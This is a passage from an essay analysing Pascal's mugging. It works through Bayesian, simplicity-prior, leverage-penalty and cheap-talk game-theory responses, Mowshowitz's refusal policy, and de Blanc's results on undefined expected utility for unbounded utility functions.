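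One commenter answered that a single probability for "any promise" obscures the different probabilities of particular promises. You might think there is one chance in 10^30 that the mugger has magical powers and will keep any promise he makes, but if he then promises to do an easy card trick, you would put the probability that he keeps his promise at about 0.8. The post's author replied that the chance of him doing the trick by magic is still tiny. This reply is fair. Small promises are more credible because ordinary people can do card tricks, but it doesn't follow that someone who could magically grant a thousand happy days would have trouble granting a million.

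The objection does overlook what the promise tells Pascal about the person making it. Let d be his prior probability that the mugger is a genuine operator who will keep any promise. Let a(n) be the probability that a genuine operator promises n happy days, and l(n) the probability that anybody else does. As long as the result is small, Bayes' rule gives

P(genuine operator | promise of n) ≈ d × a(n) / l(n)

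Pascal's belief shrinks when he hears n if genuine operators promise that amount less often than liars do, even though d is fixed and the magic works equally well for every n. With Bostrom's figure of 10^−16 for d, the offer is worth less than 1 util only if a(n)/l(n) is below 10^16/n.

| Happy days promised | How much rarer the promise must be among operators than among liars |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | No rarer |
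| 10^18 (Bostrom's offer) | 100 times |
| 10^30 | 10^14 times |
| 10^100 | 10^84 times |

Pascal could reasonably think that con men make Bostrom's offer more than a hundred times as often as real operators would. But the required ratio of false offers to real ones grows with the size of the promise, and an operator who can create happy days without giving anything up has no obvious reason to make only small offers.

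A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that genuine muggers can't be equally likely to name every number, so a liar who keeps adding arrows will eventually name one that a genuine mugger would be unlikely to name. But liars can't be equally likely to name every number either. The probability of naming n must therefore eventually fall for both groups as n grows, and to cap the expected harm, it must fall faster for genuine muggers than for liars, by a factor of n.

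Another commenter on the 2010 post imagined "Pascal's Reformed Mugger", who offers the victim any amount of utility he asks for and wants nothing in return. Because the victim chooses the number, he can't infer anything about the mugger's motives from it. If his belief in the mugger's powers stays fixed, a larger request is always better, so there is no best request. To know where to stop, he needs a view about how much such a being would deliver, which he can't get from the argument about the maximising mugger.

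### Pascal tries out some functions

Hiller and Hasan's dialogue shows how hard it is to find a function that falls fast enough. When Pascal refuses to give a single probability, the mugger asks him for a formula instead. Pascal suggests that the probability of receiving x promised days of bliss is

1 / (10^6 × (x + 1,000))

Pascal puts the probability that the mugger will keep a promise of one day at about one in a billion. As the number of days promised grows, this probability falls fast enough that no promise has an expected value above a millionth of a day. The mugger then asks how likely a mugger is to promise x days, and Pascal guesses 1/2^x. On these figures, handing over the wallet has an expected value of about two billionths of a day.

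The mugger now says that whenever he promises x days, his Boss will have 2^x of his colleagues silently promise the same amount. Each of them is as likely to deliver as he is. In Pascal's sum, the 2^x promisers cancel out the 1/2^x chance of hearing the promise, so the terms approach a millionth of a day and the infinite sum no longer converges. Pascal gives the story about the Boss odds of one in 1,000 quadrillion, but the sum is still infinite after he divides it by 10^18.

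The Boss succeeds because she raises the stakes without changing the x in Pascal's formula. If the mugger says "100 days", the offer now totals about 1.3 × 10^32 days, but Pascal still gives each promise the probability he would give to 100 days. After he allows for his doubts about the Boss, the offer is still worth about 115,000 days to him. A cap has to apply to the total at stake, however the mugger divides it up.

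Pascal replaces x with 2^x in his formula, which makes the sum converge again. He believes this solves the problem, but the value of an offer still has no cap. If the mugger promises x days and 2^x colleagues do the same, the whole offer is worth about x/10^6 days under the new formula. For a promise of 100 million days, that comes to 100 days, more than enough to justify handing over the wallet. Extra doubt about the Boss only means that the mugger needs a larger x. The sum is small only because Pascal thinks he will almost certainly never hear such a promise.

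Pascal could fix this too, but the mugger's more basic complaint is that the new formula is "rather ad hoc". Pascal admits that he has no idea what the function should look like, except that he wants to avoid a diverging sum. He sees only four options. If the probability has a lower limit, or falls only as fast as the rewards rise, he ends up paying. The other two options, changing the function after every new offer and refusing to give one, are both ad hoc.

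The complaint is only partly fair. Bayes' rule requires Pascal to change his probability in response to a new offer. But if he chooses the function because it lets him keep his wallet, his beliefs are no longer a reason for keeping it.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* argues that the probability should fall exactly in proportion as the reward rises, so that a mugger can't gain by splitting up his request. If the probability fell faster, he could ask for a penny 2,000 times instead of asking for $20 once. The victim might accept each small deal and reject the large one, even though the totals are the same. But in the essay's example the mugger announces at the start that he will ask another 1,999 times, so the victim can treat the requests as one large offer and avoid the inconsistency.

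A commenter on the 2010 post proposed an "Anti-Mugging Axiom", which requires that, for any given state of knowledge, the probability of an event times its utility stay below some limit. Another reader noticed a loophole. The mugger changes the victim's state of knowledge by naming a number, so each number could come with its own limit, and the limits could grow without bound. Requiring the same limit for every state of knowledge would close the loophole, but the commenter saw that this goes too far. If the limit were 50 utils, no evidence could raise the probability of a prize worth 100,000 utils above 1 in 2,000, even if the prize were real.

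### Why a simplicity prior fails

A simplicity prior is less ad hoc, since we have reasons unrelated to muggers for preferring simple hypotheses. But each extra bit of description only halves the probability, so the prior would offset the stakes only if the description grew by one bit every time the harm doubled.

*Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) applies this to a "Matrix Lord", Yudkowsky's name for a being who runs our world as a simulation. The hypothesis that the mugger is a Matrix Lord would need a description about 332 bits long to offset an offer to save 10^100 lives. Yudkowsky thinks this is plausible, since a full description has to cover the Lord's universe and state of mind. He also says he would give a random person less than one chance in 10^18 of being a Matrix Lord, so Bostrom's offer doesn't trouble him. But offsetting an offer to save a googolplex lives would take a description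 on the order of a googol (10^100) bits long, even though a short program can specify a googolplex.

Things get worse once we include what the mugger says. Let s(n) be the weight that a simplicity prior gives to the number n. Suppose one stranger in 10^20 has the power to cause some vast harm and will use it if refused, and the size of the harm is n with probability s(n). Such a stranger announces the true size with probability 10^−6. A powerless stranger makes a threat of this kind with probability 10^−4 and also picks his number according to its simplicity. Then

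P(H(n) | T(n)) ≈ (10^−20 × s(n) × 10^−6) / (10^−4 × s(n)) = 10^−22

A complicated number is as unlikely to be the size of a real harm as it is to occur to a liar, so the number's simplicity cancels out. The victim's belief in the threat therefore doesn't fall as n grows, and the expected harm has no cap.

A maximising liar would name 3^^^^3 more often than its simplicity suggests, but the probability that he names it can't exceed 1. If its simplicity gives it a weight of 2^−50, his preference for it can reduce the victim's belief by a factor of at most 2^50, or about 10^15, which is negligible compared with 3^^^^3.

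Yudkowsky also considered penalising hypotheses that need huge amounts of computation. This would defeat the mugger, but it would also suggest that the galaxies are probably "tiny lights on a painted backdrop", because a backdrop takes less computing. When a commenter said that he takes threats less seriously as they get larger, Yudkowsky replied that we can't assign an event a lower probability just because it would be terrible. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had to calculate whether it could ignite the atmosphere, however bad that would have been. This example is less persuasive against the commenter's habit, because the physicists were not judging a claim made by someone with a reason to lie, as a mugger has.

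### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better reason for the prior to fall. In the comments on Yudkowsky's original post, he proposed that situations in which many people get hurt correlate only weakly with what a random person claims to be able to cause. Yudkowsky at first took this for an arbitrary penalty on large harms, but then saw an argument for it, which is that 3^^^^3 people can't all have sole control over whether the others live.

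*Pascal's Muggle* develops this into a "leverage penalty". Suppose at most ten events decide any one person's fate, and at most ten people are responsible for each event. Then at most 100 people decide any one person's fate, so a population of N people has at most 100N links between a person and someone who decides that person's fate. Anyone who controls the fates of n people has n of these links, so at most 100N/n people can have that much control. A randomly chosen person therefore has at most a 100/n chance of being one of them.

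Hanson's prior resembles the 1/N prior in Laplace's urn, but Hanson derives his by counting rather than assuming it, as Laplace did. This prior gives the victim a reason to doubt his importance, and that reason does not depend on wanting to keep his money.

The leverage penalty does not produce a cap by itself, and Yudkowsky gives two reasons for combining it with a simplicity prior. One is that a victim could still haggle. If he assigns a probability of exactly 1/3^^^3 to an offer to save 3^^^3 lives for five dollars, he expects his money to save one life. If he thinks this is too expensive, he can suggest paying a penny to save a 500th as many lives. Under the penalty, the smaller offer is 500 times as probable, so he expects the penny to save one life too, and he pays it.

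The other reason is that the expected values add up to infinity. The chance of saving 3^^^3 people adds one expected life saved, the chance of saving 3^^^3 + 1 adds another, and so on. A cap requires the sum of n × g(n) to be finite, but every term here is the same size.

Both penalties together can cap the victim's expected loss. In the example with the simplicity prior, multiplying the prior probability of H(n) by 100/n reduces his belief from 10^−22 to 10^−20/n. If n counts lives, his expected loss is then 10^−20 lives for a threat of any size. The cap still requires liars to name each number at least roughly as often as its simplicity suggests. If they avoided some number, a threat that used it would be more credible.

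The penalty also depends on what we count. One commenter on the original post imagined a mugger who threatens to create a factory farm with 3^^^^^3 pigs. If pigs matter morally but the victim could never have found himself to be one, counting people gives him no reason to doubt the threat. Another commenter imagined a single giant mind whose death would be as bad as 3^^^^3 human deaths. Yudkowsky later proposed that instead of people we count the points in a network of causes and effects, which would cover the pigs and probably the giant mind. His proposal needs a finite network, and he admits that infinite ones may be a problem.

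*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that the penalty makes us too pessimistic about ordinary problems. If stopping global warming would affect trillions of future people, we would have to start out believing that our chance of doing anything about it is about one in trillions. Yudkowsky answers that evidence can raise this estimate. He supposes that the future could hold 10^80 centuries of life, and that its fate depends on the roughly 100 billion humans who have lived so far. He puts the prior probability of being in such a position at about 10^−68. Overcoming that prior takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and he estimates that our eyes send us a million bits every second. Looking around a room provides such evidence because hardly anyone but an inhabitant of Earth would have the same experiences.

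### What evidence could persuade the victim?

That answer doesn't work for much larger numbers. In Yudkowsky's story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and the victim refuses because the prior probability of having so much influence is about one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky, and people in the street start screaming. The victim is now willing to believe he has met a Matrix Lord, but not that his five dollars will save a googolplex lives.

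The victim would need about a googol bits of evidence to change his mind. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of human experience could never favour one hypothesis over another by more than 10^(10^26) to 1, which is far less than a googolplex, or 10^(10^100), to 1. Long before the evidence became strong enough, a hallucination caused by his neurons rearranging themselves by chance would be more likely than the threat being real.

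A few days later, a colleague at the victim's physics institute shows him simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. He rejects them because they imply that humanity could one day have a googolplex descendants, which would give people alive today too much influence. This seems to me the most damaging consequence of the penalty, since a rule meant for dealing with muggers now makes him reject a physical theory that fits the evidence.

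Yudkowsky proposed a partial solution. Suppose the mugger offers to save 3^^^3 lives for five dollars, and the torn sky is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth. The victim's probability that the mugger is honest rises from 1/3^^^3 to 10^9/3^^^3, so paying saves a billion lives in expectation. The victim pays, although he is still practically certain that the mugger is lying. He would pay just as readily if the mugger had said 3^^^4, because the expected number of lives saved depends only on the strength of the evidence. This reasoning lets the victim respond to what he sees, but Yudkowsky calls it "overly clever" and is uneasy about it.

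Yudkowsky says that if he saw the sky open, he would decide that his prior had been wrong and start listening to the mugger. He would not do this if the mugger merely asked him to imagine it. He accepts that this is incoherent and defends it by pointing to his limited computing power. Nobody can see everything that follows from their beliefs, so strong evidence for something they thought almost impossible can reveal a mistake in their prior.

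This defence is weak, because Yudkowsky has already worked out how he would react, and his present probability has to take that into account. If he thinks the sky has a one in a billion chance of opening, and that the mugger would then have a one in a thousand chance of telling the truth, he must already give the mugger at least one chance in 10^12 of telling the truth. For an offer of 3^^^3 lives, that is easily enough to make him pay now. Limited computing power can explain why he hadn't noticed the conflict, but it doesn't justify keeping the tiny prior once he has.

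Yudkowsky still knew of no better prior than one combining the two penalties. He was looking for a prior that an AI could use, and he called the problem "wide-open".

### Cheap words and coin tosses

A victim could instead distrust the mugger's words. Anybody can say a large number, so he might think liars make huge threats far more often than beings who could carry them out. Evidence affects this kind of penalty differently.

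Suppose again that one stranger in 10^20 has extraordinary powers, and that the mugger threatens 10^30 lives. One victim thinks powerful beings always mean their threats but are 10^30 times less likely than liars to make this one. A second victim applies a leverage penalty and thinks even a powerful being has only one chance in 10^30 of making so many lives depend on what the victim does. For simplicity, suppose the second victim learns nothing from hearing the threat. Both victims then start with a probability of 10^−50 that the lives are really at stake.

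The mugger now asks each of them to toss his own coin 200 times and correctly predicts every toss. If we rule out trickery, a powerless liar would manage this about once in 1.6 × 10^60 attempts.

| Source of the victim's doubt | Probability of the harm before the tosses | Probability after the tosses |
|---|---|---|
| The mugger's words are cheap | 10^−50 | Nearly 1 |
| Nobody is likely to have so much leverage | 10^−50 | About 10^−30 |

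The tosses almost rule out the possibility that the mugger is a powerless liar, which was the first victim's only reason for doubt. The second victim is now convinced of the mugger's powers but still doubts that 10^30 lives depend on whether he hands over his wallet. To persuade him, the mugger would need to provide evidence about those lives, for example by letting him inspect the simulation that contains them.

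For a threat of 3^^^^3 deaths, coin tosses would not persuade the first victim either. To keep his expected loss below a cap, he must think that liars make this threat more often than powerful beings do, by a factor close to 3^^^^3. Only a demonstration that would be impossible for a liar to fake could overcome that factor, and the victim can never be that sure of his coin or his own eyes.

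## What happens when muggers adapt to sceptical victims

A victim who distrusts huge threats because so many come from liars is relying on liars to keep making them. But a liar names a huge number only because he expects it to work. If every victim accepted the argument from the maximising mugger and refused to pay, a mugger would gain nothing by naming a larger number and would have no reason to make the threat at all. A huge number would then no longer suggest that the speaker was a maximiser. If the only people still making huge threats were those who meant them, victims would have good reason to start paying again, and the liars would return.

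The argument therefore needs a pattern of threats and responses that doesn't undermine itself. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, call such a pattern an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing his behaviour while everyone else's stays the same.

### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk when sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain when such messages carry information. In their example, a company wants to give Sally a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low, but only Sally knows which it is. If she prefers the job that matches her ability, she tells the truth and the company believes her. But if she wants the demanding job either way, perhaps because it pays better, she will always claim high ability,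 and the company learns nothing from her claim.

The mugger wants the wallet whether or not he has any powers. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* that when a speaker always wants the same one of two responses, no equilibrium conveys any information. The speaker is "babbling", and the listener does best to ignore him and keep their existing beliefs.

Subtracting a fixed amount from the mugger's number doesn't help either. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally wants the company to think she is somewhat abler than she is. If the company subtracts a fixed amount from every claim, she can add the same amount to hers. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker with such a limited motive to exaggerate can still convey a rough range in equilibrium, though not an exact figure. The mugger's motive has no such limit, because he never minds if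 the victim overestimates the danger.

A threat states what the speaker intends to do, and Farrell and Rabin give two tests for such statements. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants it believed only when it is true, and self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to do what he said. "I'm going to the restaurant on the corner" passes both tests when two friends want to eat together. The mugger's threat fails both, because he wants the victim to believe it whether or not it is true, and carrying it out after the victim has refused gains him nothing. A genuine threat must therefore come from somebody who would carry it out anyway. *Signaling Games* (2007) calls a player who is bound to a fixed strategy in this way a "behavioral type".

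### When refusing everyone is stable

None of these works discusses Pascal's mugging, but a simple model based on their ideas shows how muggers would adapt. With probability g(n), a stranger threatens a harm of size n and will cause it if the victim refuses to pay. With total probability L, the stranger is a liar, who has no powers and can threaten a harm of any size or make no threat. All other strangers make no threat. Paying costs the victim c.

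Suppose first that lying is free and the victim refuses everyone. Liars then earn nothing whatever they say, so they have no reason to prefer one number to another. Let l(n) be the probability that the stranger is a liar who threatens n. Refusing that threat is the victim's best choice only if its expected harm is no more than the cost of paying:

n × g(n) / [g(n) + l(n)] ≤ c

Rearranging this gives the number of liars the victim needs:

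l(n) ≥ g(n) × (n − c) / c

The victim never has reason to pay when n is no greater than c. For the larger threats, we can add up both sides over every n. The liars' probabilities add up to at most L, so refusing everyone can be stable only if

sum of g(n) × (n − c), over every n greater than c, ≤ c × L

Suppose c is 5 utils, L is 0.001, g(100) = 10^−6 and g(1,000,000) = 10^−9. The left-hand side is then about 0.0011 and the right-hand side is 0.005, so the condition holds. A billion strangers would include a million liars, and fewer than a quarter of them would be enough to meet the condition.

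| Size of threat | Genuine threats per billion strangers | Liars needed to justify refusing | Chance that the threat is then genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 19,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 199,999 | 1 in 200,000 |

Now suppose that one stranger in ten trillion genuinely threatens a harm of 10^12 utils, so that g(10^12) = 10^−13. This adds about 0.1 to the left-hand side, and the condition fails by a factor of twenty. Refusing that threat would be justified if there were 20 million liars per billion strangers, but there are only a million.

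In that case, the victim ends up paying everyone. There are too few liars to discredit every size of threat, so at least one size is always worth paying for, and the liars all switch to sizes he pays for. Only genuine threateners still use the sizes the liars abandon, so he pays for those too. He keeps paying for the two smaller threats only if few enough liars use them, so at least 781,001 of the million liars must name 10^12.

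This case includes the maximising muggers again, and the victim knows that practically everyone who threatens 10^12 utils is one of them. But refusing still carries an expected harm of at least 100 utils, which is more than the 5 utils the victim would lose by paying.

### When lying costs a little

The refusal in the first example is stable only if liars keep making threats in roughly the right proportions, even though nobody ever pays them. This is a weak point because the liars have no reason either to continue or to stop.

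Lying usually has a cost. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, lists penalties for being caught, the effort of faking evidence, and a plain dislike of lying. Suppose making a false threat costs a liar a tenth of what he would gain from a payment. If the victim refuses everyone, liars have nothing to gain and go silent. Any threat the victim hears must then be genuine, so he would want to pay. Refusing everyone is therefore never stable, however small the cost of lying, as long as some genuine threats exceed c.

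Paying everyone is also unstable when the condition above holds by some margin. All million liars would start making threats, and threats of at least one size would become so unreliable that the victim should refuse to pay.

The stable pattern lies in between. The victim pays one threat in ten, chosen at random, so that a liar's average gain equals his cost. Of the million liars, 218,999 make threats, in the proportions shown in the table, and the rest keep quiet. If more liars named a particular number, the victim would stop paying those who named it. If fewer did, he would always pay them, and more liars would switch to that number.

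The victim is willing to choose at random only if paying and refusing are equally good. This fixes the probability that a threat is genuine:

P(H(n) | T(n)) = g(n) / [g(n) + g(n) × (n − c) / c] = c/n

A threat of 100 utils is genuine one time in 20, and a threat of a million is genuine one time in 200,000. In both cases, refusing has an expected harm of 5 utils. Adaptive muggers therefore cap the expected harm of refusing at what the victim would lose by complying.

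The victim pays for a threat of a million no more often than for a threat of 100. This is an instance of a general rule in Wolitzky's lecture that, in equilibrium, a speaker who wants the same thing whatever the truth is must do equally well with every message he sends. If the penalty for lying grew with the size of the lie, as in Kartik's model, the victim would pay more often for bigger threats, but any threat that liars used would still have a c/n chance of being genuine.

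This adaptation fills a gap in the case for a cap, which depends on liars naming large numbers often enough to discredit them. Adaptive liars do so because they switch to any number that victims believe too readily. But they can't make genuine threats any rarer, and in the example with 10^12 there are too few liars to discredit the number.

The model also supports the discount, since a larger threat is more likely to be a lie. But it doesn't support the claim that a large threat is evidence against itself, because the stranger's threat raises the probability that refusing him will cause a harm of a million utils from one in a billion to one in 200,000. This increase depends partly on the assumption that genuine threateners always speak up.

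To look for a reversal, we have to add beings who make the same threat but cause the harm if the victim *pays*. The victim will then pay only if H(n) is more probable than C(n) by at least c/n. If C(n) is more probable, he always refuses, and liars who lose anything by making that threat stop making it. So these liars threaten him only when H(n) is more probable than C(n), which is the opposite of a reversal. They choose victims who have some reason to pay, whereas the original argument treats the presence of liars as a sign that paying is dangerous.

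### What the model takes for granted

The model assumes that genuine threateners state the true size of the harm. Suppose instead that they choose their numbers as freely as liars do. If everyone states numbers unrelated to the true harm, the victim learns nothing from them and can only consider the average harm from refusing a threat. If all the liars make threats, this average is about 1.1 utils in the first example, so he refuses everyone. Including the genuine threats of 10^12 raises it to about 101 utils, so he pays everyone. Whether he should pay still depends on how common genuine threats are.

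The model also gives every mugger the same demand and every liar the same cost of lying. Liars may be rarer in reality than in the model, because people seem to lie less than game theory predicts, as Farrell and Rabin point out. Fewer liars would make refusal harder to sustain. Hiller and Hasan doubt that a being with vast powers would bother with Pascal's wallet, which is a reason to make g(n) smaller, and a smaller g(n) makes refusal easier to sustain.

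Most importantly, everyone in the model knows g(n). Muggers can learn by trial and error whether victims pay, but nobody can measure how often strangers make genuine threats of 10^12 utils. A one-in-ten-trillion chance was enough to change the answer from refusing everyone to paying everyone. The victim still needs a prior for threats he has no experience of, however well he and the mugger understand each other.

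### Being known as somebody who pays

Another reason to refuse is that paying attracts more muggers. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* wrote that if he took such threats seriously, anyone could "yank my chain" by naming a big enough number, and that things would become intolerable "once word gets around". Yudkowsky had wondered in the post whether he had an instinct to resist exploitation by arguments "anyone could make".

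Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on rationality, developed this thought in a reply to *Pascal's Muggle*, the story in which the mugger tears open the sky. He observed that muggers carry guns because people pay muggers with guns, and that muggers would point bananas if people paid for that too. He would therefore refuse the mugger at first but pay once the sky had opened. Until then, a liar and anybody who copied him could profit from the claim, but a liar would have to spend far more than five dollars to produce the display. In the model too, if lying costs more than the payment is worth, liars keep quiet even when the victim always pays, so he can safely believe the threats he hears.

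Mowshowitz split Yudkowsky's leverage penalty into two parts, a rule against rewarding people for saying larger numbers and the correct use of Bayes' rule. The first part doesn't apply to numbers we can check. If a calculation shows a project would save 20,000 birds rather than 2,000, we can care much more about it, but we shouldn't be moved by a figure somebody made up for a pamphlet.

The rule against rewarding larger numbers does not assume that the mugger is lying. Mowshowitz thought the probability that the mugger was a Matrix Lord was much higher than five in a googolplex. He conceded that paying had a large positive expected value on the usual calculation, but he still wouldn't pay.

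Comparing policies in the first example, where lying costs a tenth of the payment, shows the difference. The losses include both the payments and the harms the victim fails to prevent.

| Victim's policy | Liars who make threats, per billion strangers | Victim's expected loss, in utils |
|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone | 1,000,000 | 5,005,005 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 1,100,000 |
| Pay one threat in ten, as in the equilibrium | 218,999 | 1,100,000 |
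| Pay slightly less than one threat in ten | 0 | About 990,500 |

The last policy is the best of the four. It makes lying barely unprofitable, so every threat the victim hears is genuine. But under this policy he refuses about nine in ten of those threats, knowing that the harm will follow. He refuses because a habit of paying more often would bring the liars back, and not because the threat is probably false, since he is certain that it is true.

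The victim must be able to commit to such a policy in advance. Wolitzky notes that listeners in cheap-talk games can't do this, which is why the policy is not an equilibrium. A victim who was free to reconsider would pay if he knew the threat was genuine.

A victim's policy can affect what he should believe, but only through what muggers already expect of him. If muggers know he pays, more liars will approach him, so each threat he hears is weaker evidence of danger. If paying today would attract liars tomorrow, he should weigh that along with the loss of his wallet when deciding whether to pay, but it has no bearing on whether the stranger in front of him has any powers.

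If the victim could pay in secret and was sure that nobody would ever threaten him again, this reason to refuse would disappear, but the threat would be just as credible. Mowshowitz would still refuse. He relies on logical decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if he were setting the output of his whole decision method, because other people may share or predict that method. On this view, even a secret payment is tied to whether muggers make such threats at all. This is also a reason to refuse, but it doesn't make the threat less likely to be true.

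A reader of Mowshowitz's reply objected that if the victim gives the mugger's claim any ordinary small probability, the money he would lose to a lifetime of liars is negligible compared with a googolplex lives. The model supports this objection. When it includes the genuine threats of 10^12 utils, refusing everyone loses about 101 million utils per billion strangers, while paying everyone loses about 5 million. The victim's best policy is then to pay everyone, including the liars.

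Mowshowitz had two answers. The first was that his decision is also linked to those of people in the other simulated worlds, and even to those of the Matrix Lords, so enormous stakes also favour refusing. Like the reversal, this depends on guesses about beings nobody has met. The second was that, before meeting a mugger, he doesn't expect much value from genuine muggers who offer a googolplex of utility without evidence. That is a belief about how rare genuine muggers are, so it limits g(n), and the policy was supposed to make such a limit unnecessary.

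## What coherence requires beyond this one threat

Mowshowitz's case for refusing depended on what he believed before he met any mugger. Such prior beliefs also determine whether a victim who treats a large threat as evidence against itself can be a coherent expected-utility maximiser. Coherence has three requirements. The victim's degrees of belief must obey the axioms of probability. Every option must have a defined expected utility, or the instruction to maximise it is meaningless. And he must not accept a set of bets that together lose him money whatever happens. Distrusting muggers is compatible with the first requirement but does very little to help him meet the other two.

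### Counter-evidence and the axioms

The probability axioms require that probabilities are never negative, that a certainty has a probability of 1, and that the probability that one of two incompatible possibilities is true is the sum of their probabilities. They allow a threat to be evidence against itself. Suppose a million strangers ask for money, and half of them make the same enormous threat.

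| | Would cause the harm if refused | Harmless | Probability of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers who make the threat | 1 | 499,999 | 2 in a million |
| Strangers who make no threat | 9 | 499,991 | 18 in a million |
| All strangers | 10 | 999,990 | 10 in a million |

The threat lowers the probability of the harm from 10 in a million to 2 in a million. Both figures come from counts, so beliefs that match them must satisfy the probability axioms.

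The last row has to be the average of the other two, as in the example of the lost keys. This rule is called conservation of expected evidence. If the victim treats a threat as evidence against the harm, he must treat the absence of a threat as evidence for it, rather than as no evidence.

Under a similar rule, the Reflection Principle, your present degree of belief should equal the average of the degrees of belief you expect to have later. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe an exception. Suppose you think a number is equally likely to be any whole number, so you give it a 1/2 chance of being odd. Somebody then tells you which of the sets {1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12} and so on contains it. Each set has one odd number and two even ones, so your belief falls to 1/3 whichever set you hear. The standard axioms exclude this case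 because they don't allow equal probabilities for infinitely many numbers. A victim who follows them can't expect everything the stranger might say, and silence too, to be reassuring.

### Muggings without a mugger

If the mugger's threat made H(n) less probable, H(n) was more probable before he spoke. The victim must therefore already have had some way of dealing with enormous harms that nobody had announced. In the earlier example, the expected harm was 10 billion utils before the threat.

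The same problem can arise without a mugger. Suppose the victim, sitting at home, imagines that 10^30 utils of harm will follow unless he posts five dollars to a stranger. There is no speaker whose motives he could distrust, so the argument from the maximising mugger gives him no reason to lower the probability. He can say that posting the money might equally well cause the harm, but then he is relying on the two dangers cancelling and no longer on his views about liars.

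*Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again* turns this worry into a dialogue. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer also runs the laboratory closest to a vaccine, but it is £2 short on its electricity bill. Pascal can save humanity by buying the stranger a pint. He gives the plague a probability of one in a billion, and the rest of the story, if the plague is real, one in a million. The stranger has brought published research which estimates that ten quadrillion people could live in the future, so the expected benefit of the pint is

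10^−9 × 10^−6 × 10^16 = 10 lives

Pascal replies that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early anyway, which cuts the benefit to a tenth of a life. The stranger says this is still worth 200 days, and Pascal buys the pint. The correct figure is 2,000 days, since the stranger counts a life as 20,000.

The stranger is an obvious suspect, but he took his large number from academic papers rather than making it up to beat rival muggers, so it is weaker evidence about his motives than 3^^^^3 would be. He then warns Pascal that the future of humanity will go on mugging him for the rest of his life, without anyone's help. For example, when Pascal drives to one of two shops, one route may take him past a diplomatic building, where he has a tiny chance of hitting an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war.

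Pascal invents a story in which shopping near the building could lower the risk. The shop there has calming blue branding, while its rival's is a fierce orange. His custom might keep the blue shop open long enough for some future leader to shop there and avoid a rash decision. The mugger admires the story but denies that the two risks are exactly equal, and even a very small difference would matter. If Pascal expects about 10^14 future lives after allowing for early extinction, a route that raises the risk by one in 10^18 means an expected loss of a ten-thousandth of a life, or about two days. That loss could easily outweigh the inconvenience of a slightly longer drive.

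Nobody has made a threat about the shops, so no likelihood ratio can reduce the danger, and Pascal has no hope of calculating the expected utility of each route. That doesn't make him incoherent, because the number of future lives is finite and each route therefore has an expected utility.

### When expected utility has no value

Without a limit on the stakes, an option may have no finite expected utility. The standard example is the St Petersburg gamble, in which somebody flips a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 utils if the first heads comes on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 util to the expected utility (1/2 × 2, 1/4 × 4, 1/8 × 8), so the sum grows without limit. If some of the prizes were losses, the sum might swing back and forth without settling.

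In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) proved that for agents with a certain kind of prior, every untried action is a gamble of this sort, so these agents cannot count on avoiding such gambles. De Blanc was writing about theoretical designs for AI, but the proof applies to any agent that meets its assumptions.

The agent's actions are numbers that it feeds into an unknown environment, which answers each with another number. The agent has tried finitely many actions so far. The theorem assumes that:

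- the agent gives a positive probability to every computable rule for the environment that fits the results so far;
- a computer can calculate a positive lower limit on the probability of each such rule from its place in a list of all programs, as it can when the nth program gets a weight of at least 2^−n;
- the agent's utility function is unbounded, and is always at least as large in size (ignoring plus and minus signs) as some unbounded function that a computer can calculate.

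The proof looks for hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink.

1. Take an action the agent hasn't tried, and let B(x) be the largest answer that any of the programs up to number x gives for it. No computable function F can stay ahead of B. If one did, somebody could write a program that finds its own place p in the list and answers F(p). B(p) would then be at least F(p), so F would not be ahead.
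2. Turn each program into a hypothesis about the environment. The hypothesis reproduces everything the agent has seen so far, and its result for the new action has a utility at least as large in size as the program's answer.
3. A computer can calculate a lower limit on the probability of each of these hypotheses. One divided by that limit therefore grows no faster than some computable function.
4. B overtakes that function infinitely often. For infinitely many hypotheses, the probability multiplied by the size of the utility is therefore at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

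A computable utility function therefore gives every action a defined expected utility under these priors only if it is bounded.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to agents that act and perceive forever. If there is no limit on how good their perceptions can be, every policy has infinite or undefined expected utility. If there is also no limit on how bad they can be, expected utility is always undefined. This version assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which de Blanc considers perhaps the most questionable assumption. It is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families but not about the families themselves.

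This is a problem for the mugger's argument as well as for his victim. The naive calculation, which favors paying, includes only one hypothesis. When an agent of this kind includes all of them, neither paying nor refusing has a defined expected utility, so the agent can't use expected utility to rank one above the other.

Distrusting the mugger doesn't fix the sum. Even if the victim ignored every possibility in which the threat is true, he would still have to count harms of unspecified size from causes nobody has mentioned. The later proof also shows why counter-evidence can't shrink all the terms. If a hypothesis predicts everything the agent perceives, including the mugger's exact words, it assigns those words a probability of 1, so hearing them can't make the hypothesis less probable. H(n) as a whole can still lose probability, because it also covers worlds in which the mugger says nothing.

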